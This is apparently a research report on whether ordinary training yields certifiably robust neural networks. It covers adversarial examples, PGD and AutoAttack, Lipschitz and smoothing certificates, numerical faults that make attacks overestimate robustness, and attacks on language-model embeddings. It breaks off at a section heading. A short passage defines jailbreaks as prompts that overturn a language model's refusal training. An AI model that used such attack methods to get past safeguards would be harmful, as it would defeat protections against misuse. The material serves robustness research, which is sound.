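# Can ordinary training produce certifiable robustness without targeted defences?

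## What a robustness certificate requires

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated size can alter a model's answer. The idea developed around image classifiers, which were fragile in a way that did not show in their test scores. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a trained network put it in a different class. They found a nearly invisible change that worked for every picture they tried. The classifier AlexNet labelled a set of photographs, each slightly altered, as ostriches. The paper calls such inputs adversarial examples.

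Small changes chosen by search can reduce accuracy more than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The chosen changes, about 0.06 per pixel, reduced accuracy to 0%.

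*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a network's output. One unit of a network might add up n inputs with weights of average size w. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum changes by εwn. Each pixel moves by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with the number of pixels, and a photograph has a great many. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel.

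A threat model sets out what the attacker knows and may do. In most of this literature, the attacker knows the network completely and may add any perturbation δ whose size, in an agreed norm, is at most a perturbation radius ε. The two most common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any one coordinate, and ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length. A radius means little without its norm. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by one step out of 255 is an ℓ∞ change of 0.004 and an ℓ2 change of 0.22. On a full-size picture from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the same one-step change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. An attacker can also concentrate the change in fewer pixels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel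 by 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25 or a thousand by 8.

### Surviving attacks and being proved stable

A simple way to measure a model's robustness is to attack it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted radius. The share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards is its empirical robust accuracy. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find errors that PGD missed.

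Defences that seemed robust have repeatedly failed against better attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven worked by spoiling the gradients on which attacks rely. Adversarial examples still existed, and attacks that did not need clean gradients found them. Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten detection methods, and a later study led by Tramèr broke thirteen more defences, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). The field responded with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of complementary attacks with no settings to tune. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models with good reported scores did much worse under it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes worst-case probes, introduced during training,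 that exposed systematic weaknesses which standard tests still missed.

A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no change within ε alters the answer. It is a lower bound, and true robust accuracy lies between it and the empirical figure. The gap can be wide because robustness and certifiability are logically independent, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) illustrate with two examples in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A network trained on heavily augmented data may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has a formula, but the certified radii are tiny if its inputs lie close to that boundary. A certificate can also prove that a wrong answer stays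 wrong everywhere within the radius, which is why certified accuracy counts only correct answers.

Completely verifying every perturbation within the radius is NP-complete for common networks, and when Cohen and colleagues wrote, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Practical certifiers therefore give up completeness, so they may fail to certify some inputs that are robust. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calls a certifier sound if it never certifies an input that an attacker could flip, and vacuous if it certifies nothing. A certifier can be sound simply by refusing every input, so the difficulty is to remain sound while certifying a useful share of inputs at a useful radius.

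### Ordinary training and targeted defence

Engineers who want a robust network usually add a targeted defence, but they may not have to. An enormous number of networks would fit the same data, and ordinary training does not choose among them at random. Long training, large networks, or the implicit bias of the optimiser (its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well) might favour networks stable enough to certify. Goodfellow and colleagues expected otherwise. They argued that networks can represent functions that resist attack, but that standard supervised training never requires the chosen function to be one of them, so engineers have to build that requirement into the training procedure.

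Ordinary training means minimising a task loss on natural data with the usual regularisation, without adversarial examples, noise matched to a certificate, or an enforced limit on how steep the function can be. A targeted defence is anything a developer adds, in training or at run time, to resist attacks. Most methods clearly belong to one category, but four are harder to classify.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, counts as ordinary training because practitioners use it to improve accuracy on new data. But smaller weights also tend to give a flatter function, which could make weight decay an accidental defence. It seems to be a weak one. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the penalty on a linear classifier of digits from very weak to extreme, the average distortion needed to fool it on every training image rose from 0.062 to 0.14, while its test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. In *Lipschitz-Margin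 Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) attacked a much larger network that they had trained with weight decay alone on SVHN, a set of photographed digits. Its accuracy was 98.31% on clean images, 20.98% under ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5 and 2.02% at size 1.0.

Data augmentation can be ordinary training or a targeted defence. Shifting or cropping training images is ordinary because it imitates variation that the test set will contain. Adding Gaussian noise at the level that a certificate will later use is targeted, and so is training on adversarial examples, which rarely occur naturally.

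Denoised smoothing obtains certificates by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of a classifier. Denoisers are often trained as part of an image generator, and that training may be entirely ordinary, but using one to obtain certificates is still a defence added at run time. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction in its tables, marking which methods use only off-the-shelf parts and which needed a specially trained one.

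Refusal training is hard to classify. Developers train language models to decline certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the forbidden answer anyway. Refusal training is a defence against misuse in the everyday sense, but it also defines the right answer, much as labels do for photographs. Without it, a model would have no refusals for a jailbreak to overturn. This report therefore counts plain refusal training as ordinary training, and counts training on jailbreak prompts or filtering them out as targeted defences. Readers who draw this line elsewhere will interpret the language-model evidence differently.

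### The Lipschitz certificate

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that the best current certificates for ℓ2 perturbations either bound how steep the network is or average its outputs over noise. The steepness bound is older and takes only a few lines to derive.

Let F be the function that turns an input x into one score per class, with the highest score deciding the answer. F has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L if, for every x and every δ,

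‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

In words, no change in the input can grow by more than a factor L on its way to the output. Let A be the winning class at x, and let m be the output margin, the gap between A's score and the highest score of any other class. Now pick any rival class B and perturb the input by δ. The score of A moves by some amount a and the score of B by some amount b, so the gap between them is at least

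m + a − b.

The attacker wants a to be negative and b to be positive. But a and b are two components of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), and that vector is no longer than L‖δ‖. Therefore a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under this limit, the most damaging choice is to spend half of the squared budget on each score, pushing A down by L‖δ‖/√2 and B up by the same amount. Together they close the gap by √2 L‖δ‖, and so

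gap after the perturbation ≥ m − √2 L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive, whichever rival one picked, as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this certificate, which takes one run of the network to compute once L is known. For ℓ∞ perturbations the same reasoning gives m/(2L), with L measured in that norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that this bound is tight, because some functions with constant L lose their margin at exactly this distance. Improving the formula therefore requires knowing more about the network than m and L.

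The certified radius, m/(√2 L), depends on the ratio of the output margin m to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying the last layer of a network by ten makes both m and L ten times larger, so the radius stays the same, as do the decision boundaries. A growing output margin is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself. An attacker has to overcome the input margin, which is the distance from x to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. The certified radius is a guaranteed minimum for that distance.

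With a comfortable margin of m = 10 and L = 1,000, for example, the radius is 10/1,414, or about 0.007. A change of that size to a single colour value is less than two steps out of 255. Papers on Lipschitz certificates for CIFAR-10 report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.14 to 0.42. Papers on smoothing use radii of 0.25 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 to 3.0 on ImageNet. The radius in the example is about 20 times smaller than the smallest of these for CIFAR-10 and about 70 times smaller than the smallest for ImageNet.

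L = 1,000 is a fair choice. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so people usually bound each layer separately and multiply the results. The layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues listed for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000. For a small network on MNIST, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a simple bound of about 2,042 and a sharper one of about 800, while the steepest slope between any two test images in the sample was 18.9. The bounds become much looser with depth. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compares ResNet-110, a common deep image classifier, with LiResNet, an architecture designed to limit the layer bounds. It estimates the local slope near each input by gradient ascent and compares it with the product of the layer bounds.

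| Network | Estimated local slope | Provable bound |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, no noise in training | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110, noise of σ = 0.25 in training | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-110, noise of σ = 1.0 in training | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ |
| LiResNet, no noise in training | 22 | 37 |

Dividing any realistic margin by 10¹⁰ gives a certificate of practically zero. Training with noise made the ResNet far smoother near the data, according to the gradient-ascent estimate of its slope, but did not usefully improve the bound. Using the estimated slope in the formula instead would not give a proof, because gradient ascent can miss places steeper than the ones it finds.

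A tiny certified radius can mean that the network is steep, or that the computed bound on its slope is too loose to show that it isn't. In an ordinary MNIST network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found a median certified radius of 0.012, while the median attack needed a perturbation of 0.97, about eighty times larger. Nearly all of this gap came from the loose bound, which was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. The remaining steps of the argument lost only a factor of two. When they trained the same network with a targeted defence, a loss that pushed m up relative to L, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the median attack on the undefended network had needed.

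In other cases, the certified radius is small because the network's margin really does fall steeply. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. No sound certifier could give that image a larger radius, and by the inequality above, no valid Lipschitz constant for that network can be lower than about 100. They also plotted a classifier with L fixed at 1 by construction, and its certified radius for the same image was about 0.24.

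But fixing L by construction isn't enough. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with L = 1 whose training ignored the margin gives certificates that are correct but close to zero. Designers have to constrain the layers and also choose a loss that rewards margin. The results are then respectable, though accuracy drops somewhat. The comparison in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) includes one such network for CIFAR-10, which classifies 71.6% of clean images correctly and has certified accuracies of 64.0% at 36/255 and 49.0% at 108/255.

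Certifying robustness with little computation has two further requirements. First, L must be a true upper bound when calculated in a real computer's arithmetic. A popular way of estimating a layer's steepness approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that passed 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, although attacks inside that radius succeeded on an even larger share. Second, the network must have a finite L. Standard attention, the layer that language models depend on, does not have one. Text also needs certificates over tokens, which count edits rather than distances.

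### The smoothing certificate

Randomized smoothing avoids the network's own Lipschitz constant altogether. Take any classifier f and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x, many times over. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever class f gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f returns class A on the noisy copies with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns A for every perturbation of ℓ2 length less than

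R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a fraction p of the distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the mean. The theorem holds for any f, so f can be a network of any size or architecture, including one that uses attention.

The proof works by imagining the worst f that fits the facts. Perturbing the input by δ slides the whole cloud of noisy copies along by δ. All anyone knows about f is that it labels at least a share p of the original cloud as A. Where would those A-points have to lie for the slide to do the most damage? They would have to lie where the old cloud is dense compared with the new one, which is to say as far back as possible from the direction of travel. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics makes this exact: the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A behind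 it and the rival class in front. For a share p of the original cloud to lie behind the boundary, the boundary must stand σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After the slide the cloud's centre is closer to it by ‖δ‖, and the share still labelled A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This probability stays above one half exactly as long as the centre of the noise has not crossed the boundary, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). For every other f with the same p, the probability is at least as high. Because f could be the flat-boundary classifier, no larger radius can be certified from p alone.

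With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. The radius falls to 0.32 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 0.5, where the worst-case boundary passes through x itself. Both certificates divide a kind of margin by a kind of steepness. In smoothing, the margin is Φ⁻¹(p), which, as Brau and colleagues point out, is a function of the input with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The noise sets this constant, so whoever runs the procedure knows it in advance.

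No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class, then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts how often that class comes up. It uses the count to calculate a lower confidence limit on p, with an error level of 0.001. If the limit is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius; otherwise it abstains. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, for example, the limit is about 0.989. At σ = 0.25, that gives a radius of 0.57, compared with 0.58 if p were known to be 0.99. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of sampling error.

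Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If f returns A everywhere, the true radius is infinite and all 100,000 copies agree, but one can conclude only that p is at least 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, which is 0.99993. That gives R = 3.8σ (Cohen and colleagues round it to 4σ), or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. With 100,000 samples, certifying a radius of 3 therefore requires a σ of at least nearly 0.8, whatever the network.

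At σ = 0.25, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has a typical ℓ2 length of about 97, more than 160 times the radius of 0.58 that it helps to certify. Ordinary training does not include images this noisy. Cohen and colleagues explain that in high dimensions, natural images and their noisy versions hardly overlap, so a network trained only on natural images will not necessarily learn to recognise noisy ones. They trained their classifiers on images with matching Gaussian noise, which is a targeted defence, and on ImageNet reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the underlying network f. To produce g, a vote over noisy copies must be added at run time, and this is slow. Certifying a single ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the graphics card they used.

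### What ordinary training would have to deliver

To be certified by the Lipschitz route at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the smallest in common use on ImageNet, a network with an output margin of 10 would need a Lipschitz constant no higher than 14, and that bound would have to be provable from the weights. A network whose true Lipschitz constant is small still gets no certificate if the product of its layer bounds is in the billions. Ordinary training would have to produce both large margins and layers whose separate bounds multiply to a small number.

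Smoothing certifies a network from its behaviour alone, whatever the structure of its weights. Without having trained on the noise, the network would have to classify at least 97.7% of noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25, or 84.1% at σ = 0.5. The system would still take a vote over noisy copies at run time, but the network itself would need no special training. This is the weaker and more plausible sense in which ordinary training might produce certifiable robustness.

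Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as the output margin m on a correctly classified example grows, so training always pushes m up. But the loss does not penalize raising L at the same time.

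## Networks trained long after they fit the data

A network can classify every training image correctly and still have a loss above zero, so training can continue past that point. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and found that the models began to solve unseen problems long after memorising the training examples, an effect called grokking. If robustness can also emerge this late, engineers who stop training once test accuracy levels off are stopping too early.

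In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported that ordinary training can make networks robust to adversarial attacks if it continues long enough, an effect they called delayed robustness. Their simplest network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with four fully connected layers of 200 units each. They trained it on 1,000 MNIST digits and attacked the test images with PGD as training went on. Accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the training set. They then trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack also began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it nearly matched the accuracy on clean images.

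The attacks used ℓ∞ radii from 0.03 to 0.20. The smallest is about 8/255, the radius usually used on CIFAR-10 to test networks with a targeted defence, which these networks lacked. The effect also appeared in other image classifiers and in a 12-layer GPT that predicted the next character of Shakespeare. For the GPT, the attacker perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent characters. Deeper and wider networks became robust sooner, as did networks trained on more data.

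Humayun and colleagues trained their image classifiers without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each unit's input using the statistics of the current batch. When they added it, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later.

### Local complexity and region migration

Humayun and colleagues explain the effect through geometry. Most of their networks are built from ReLUs, units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network inputs at which a unit's sum is zero form a boundary. These boundaries divide the input space into a vast number of flat-sided regions. No unit switches on or off within a region, so the network computes a different affine function in each one, multiplying the input by a fixed matrix and adding a constant.

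Local complexity estimates how many boundaries pass close to an image. The procedure picks 25 random directions at right angles to one another, moves 0.005 both ways along each, and passes the resulting 50 points through the network. The estimate is the number of units whose sum is positive for some points and negative for others. Around training images, it usually fell at first, rose until the network fitted the data, and then fell again. In this last phase, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration, the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. Two-dimensional slices close to the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while slices of equal area farther away contained 32,018 and 33,273.

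The second fall always came before the rise in robustness. Batch normalisation, which places the boundaries close to the training data, weakened the migration and removed the robustness. Humayun and colleagues do not know why the migration comes so late.

But an image with few boundaries nearby can still be easy to attack. A linear classifier has no ReLU boundaries, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear unit to show how tiny changes add up. Within a single region, an attack has to move the image a distance equal to the output margin divided by the slope, and local complexity does not measure the slope. The procedure also probes only 0.005 from the image, while an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.06 on a 784-pixel digit can move it an ℓ2 distance of 0.06 × √784 = 1.68, more than 300 times as far.

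### How PGD can fail on a fragile network

In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (December 2026), van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog repeated the MNIST experiment and got the same late rise in accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.06. Accuracy was much lower when they attacked the same networks with AutoAttack+, an extended version of AutoAttack, because it could cause misclassifications that PGD had missed. They traced PGD's failures to two numerical faults that appear in very long training.

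One fault is that rounding can make the computed cross-entropy loss exactly zero. Suppose a network gives an image a score, or logit, of 20 for the correct class and 0 for the only other class. The exact loss is log(1 + e⁻²⁰), and e⁻²⁰ is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual choice, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. Adding 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 1 therefore gives exactly 1, and the computed loss is log 1 = 0. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. It starts when the correct logit leads by about 16 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 36 in 64-bit.

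PGD follows the gradient of this loss, so the rounding misdirects it. In exact arithmetic the gradient is −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ for the correct logit and +2.1 × 10⁻⁹ for the other, so the attack is directed to lower the correct score and raise the other. After rounding, the first gradient is exactly zero and only the second remains. PGD still moves, because it uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, but it is no longer directed to lower the correct score. If the lead grows to roughly 100, even the second gradient is too small for a 32-bit number to hold, so every gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

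Logits grow this large because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as confidence rises. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network fits its training data, its updates mostly scale up all the logits together, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Doubling every logit doesn't move the decision boundaries, but it can widen the gap between the top two logits from 60 to 120, where PGD has no gradient to follow. Accuracy under PGD can therefore rise while every input margin stays the same.

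An attacker can undo the scaling. ScaledPGD, introduced by van den Beemt and colleagues, shrinks the logits until no two differ by more than 20, then runs PGD as usual. Shrinking them does not change which class has the highest score, so any adversarial example the attack finds also fools the original network. Yu had already found that rounding errors make cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness and that rescaling the loss makes the attacks stronger (*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, 2025).

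The other fault is in Adam, the optimiser that Humayun and colleagues used. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. After many steps with tiny gradients, the denominator becomes tiny too. With the usual learning rate of 0.001 and constant of 10⁻⁸, the effective learning rate can approach 0.001/10⁻⁸ = 100,000. If the gradient then suddenly returns to a normal size, the weights change by a large amount.

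*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that the two faults interact under cross-entropy. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the logits sum to zero across the classes. Once the correct class's gradient rounds to zero, the sum is no longer zero, and the imbalance makes the average feature and the average weight in the last layer grow exponentially. Theory for exact arithmetic predicts that the weights grow only logarithmically. Eventually the correct class's logit lead on some images drops below 16, the missing gradient returns, and Adam amplifies it. In one run, the typical update jumped from about 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the loss rose to the level of random guessing.

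### Repairing the faults

Both faults have known repairs. A larger constant in Adam limits the effective learning rate, as does AMSGrad, a variant that divides by the largest running average so far, so the denominator never shrinks. Computing in 64-bit precision postpones softmax collapse. Van den Beemt and colleagues trained matching networks with and without these repairs and attacked them with PGD at a radius of 0.06.

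| Network and loss | Training | Late rise in accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST, squared error | Adam, constant 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| MLP on MNIST, squared error | Adam, constant 10⁻⁴ | No |
| MLP on MNIST, squared error | AMSGrad | No |
| MLP on MNIST, cross-entropy | Adam, 32-bit | Yes |
| MLP on MNIST, cross-entropy | Adam, 64-bit | No |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, squared error | Adam | Small and noisy |
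| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, squared error | AMSGrad | Smaller and steadier |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | Adam, 32-bit | Large and sudden |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | Adam, 64-bit | Similar, but later |

On MNIST, the repairs removed both the late rise and the region migration. In the squared-error network trained with standard Adam, local complexity around the training images began to fall at about the time the loss became unstable. Units then began to die, meaning they output zero for every training image. With AMSGrad, local complexity rose smoothly and levelled off, and the number of dead units stayed stable. The migration that Humayun and colleagues considered the cause of robustness therefore looks like another effect of unstable training.

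On ResNet18, 64-bit precision only delayed the rise. Without normalisation, the network's skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the logits grow so fast that they exceed the limits of 64-bit arithmetic within a million steps. The stronger attacks, AutoAttack+ on the squared-error networks and ScaledPGD on the cross-entropy networks, left practically no accuracy at a radius of 0.06, so long training had not made ResNet18 robust at that radius.

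The illusion also occurs without Adam. When van den Beemt and colleagues trained the MNIST network with plain stochastic gradient descent and cross-entropy, accuracy under PGD still rose gradually, and softmax collapse appeared at the same time.

In an experiment with an even simpler model, accuracy under PGD rose late in training, but the data leave little room for true robustness. Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression*, trained a linear classifier on synthetic points by plain gradient descent for ten million steps. In their 1,024-dimensional data, most points lie within 6 units of the plane that separates the classes. The attack may change every coordinate by 1, which can move a point about 30 units towards the plane, so even a perfect classifier would fail on almost every point. In their two-dimensional data, a perfect classifier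 would withstand the attack on about 64% of points. The gradient of the logistic loss can also round to zero when outputs are large, which can stall PGD and make accuracy look too high. Das and colleagues report no stronger attack that would rule this out.

On MNIST, the MLPs that had gone through unstable training kept part of their late gain in robustness under AutoAttack+ and ScaledPGD. An appendix figure from Humayun and colleagues similarly shows accuracy under AutoAttack rising in a run where test accuracy also improved late. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack+ may have missed some adversarial examples, or that the instability helped by killing units and leaving a smaller, simpler network. If it did help, ordinary training produced some robustness by accident. As a side effect, accuracy on clean images fell for the squared-error network and rose slightly for the cross-entropy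 network.

### Massive activations

A few weeks earlier, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) had reported delayed robustness under AutoAttack itself. Massive activations are values inside a network, typically fewer than ten, that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues described them in large language models in 2024. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in an MLP with skip connections, ResNet18 and vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from the same attention layers as language models. As the massive activations grew, local complexity fell and accuracy under AutoAttack rose.

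Softmax collapse in the attack cannot easily explain these results, because one part of AutoAttack uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Another part uses no gradients, though Fahradyan and colleagues ran it only on images.

They also offer a mechanism. Let x be the input to some layer, and let one of its units have weights w and bias b. The distance from x to the unit's boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Now suppose that one coordinate xₖ is so large that the rest of x has length less than η|xₖ|, for some η below 1. Then the distance is at least

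(|xₖ|(|wₖ| − η‖w₋ₖ‖) − |b|) / ‖w‖,

where w₋ₖ is w without its k-th weight. As long as the unit gives coordinate k enough weight to make the inner bracket positive, the bound grows in proportion to |xₖ|. A large enough activation therefore puts x as far as one likes from the boundary of every such unit. The proof for a whole network assumes that every unit in every layer meets this condition, and it leaves out attention and normalisation. It also concerns the boundaries of units and not the decision boundary, so it gives no input margin.

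To test whether massive activations cause the effect, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations in trained networks to zero. They measured consistency, the share of predictions, right or wrong, that the attack did not change. The table includes Pythia 160M, a language model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
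|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (vision transformer) | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
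| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

Removing the massive activations raised local complexity and made predictions much easier to change. But removing random activations is a weak control, because they are usually of ordinary size and setting a few to zero hardly disturbs the network. Setting the largest to zero reduced the GPT's accuracy by more than half. A network damaged that badly might give unstable answers for reasons unrelated to region migration. A better control would disturb the activations by the same amount in another direction.

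### Radius, architecture and numerical controls

The two 2026 studies conflict less than they appear to, because they tested very different radii. Fahradyan and colleagues used radii of 0.03 on MNIST, 0.01 for the GPT, 0.0025 for ResNet18 and the vision transformers, and 0.001 in the embedding space of Pythia 160M. If these are ℓ∞ radii on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, as in the other studies, then 0.0025 is less than 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Even so, if the suppression table uses the same radius, the attack changed about 60% of the intact ViT Tiny's predictions.

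Van den Beemt and colleagues attacked ResNet18 at a radius of 0.06, 24 times larger than the 0.0025 used by the other group. A network can keep many of its predictions at the smaller radius and lose nearly all of them at the larger one, so both ResNet18 results can be right. On MNIST, the radii differ only by a factor of two, and both groups found that some accuracy survived a strong attack.

The difference in radius does not explain why accuracy at one fixed radius should rise late in training, but numerical faults might. Fahradyan and colleagues trained ResNet18 with Adam and cross-entropy and without batch normalisation, the same combination in which even 64-bit precision did not prevent softmax collapse. They report no runs with AMSGrad, a larger Adam constant or 64-bit arithmetic. AutoAttack guards against numerical failures in the attack, but it cannot show whether unstable training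 changed the network. The researchers also ran it with 10 steps and 2,000 gradient-free queries instead of the default 100 and 5,000, so the full version might change some of the predictions that survived.

Rounding errors might produce some of the massive activations. Liu and colleagues found that rounding errors inflate an image classifier's features along a direction that all classes share. But in the MNIST network of Fahradyan and colleagues, the largest activations appeared in different places for different classes, which does not fit a shared direction. Rounding is an even less likely explanation in language models. When Liu and colleagues trained a GPT with 110 million parameters, computing the loss in 64-bit precision raised the mean of its logits from 183 to 498.

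It remains unclear how architecture affects delayed robustness. Van den Beemt and colleagues extrapolate from their ResNet18 results that modern networks, which combine skip connections with normalisation, will not show it under strong attacks. But the transformers of Fahradyan and colleagues have both features, and their accuracy under AutoAttack rose, at least at small radii.

The evidence from larger language models is harder to interpret. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy under attack rose along with the massive activations, but this happened relatively early in training. A language model's accuracy on clean text also rises during training, and accuracy under attack cannot exceed it, so some increase would occur anyway. The attack also perturbs embeddings directly, which someone who can only type a prompt cannot do.

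### What a formal verifier could settle

None of the three groups computed a certificate, so all of their robustness figures are upper bounds. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest using α,β-CROWN, a formal verifier, as a next step. Their MNIST network has at most 800 ReLUs, few enough for exact verification.

This kind of verifier bounds the values that each unit can take over all the inputs the attacker may choose. If a unit's sum cannot change sign, the unit is easy to handle because it acts as a fixed linear function. If the sign can change, the verifier starts with a linear approximation. If that is too loose, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The work grows with the number of units that can switch, which is close to the quantity that local complexity estimates. Region migration could therefore make networks easier to certify if it extended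 as far as the attack radius.

In the extreme case no unit can switch anywhere within ε, so the network is affine there and the certificate is exact. Let m be the correct class's lead over some rival, and let g be the gradient of that lead with respect to the input. The smallest lead that an ℓ∞ attacker can force is

m − ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. The answer is proved stable if this is positive for every rival. The inflation of logits that defeats PGD does not help a network pass, because it scales both terms equally.

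The MNIST images that survived AutoAttack+ would be the most informative to verify. If the verifier found adversarial examples for most of them, the remaining delayed robustness would also be a failure of the attacks. If it proved most of them stable, ordinary training would have produced certifiable robustness, though on an easy dataset. In that case, verifying checkpoints from before and after the loss became unstable, and matching networks trained with AMSGrad or in 64-bit precision, would show whether the instability was responsible. The verifier might also run out of time on many images, leaving their robustness unproved.

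Rounding can make a verifier's results wrong, as well as an attack's. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited rounding errors, some as small as 10⁻¹³, to find adversarial examples that state-of-the-art certificates had ruled out. Massive activations make rounding errors larger. Fahradyan and colleagues measured activations of about 15,000 in ResNet18, and at that size neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.001 apart. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks lower and upper bounds through every calculation so that the final certificate accounts for rounding.

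## How fast gradient descent widens the margin

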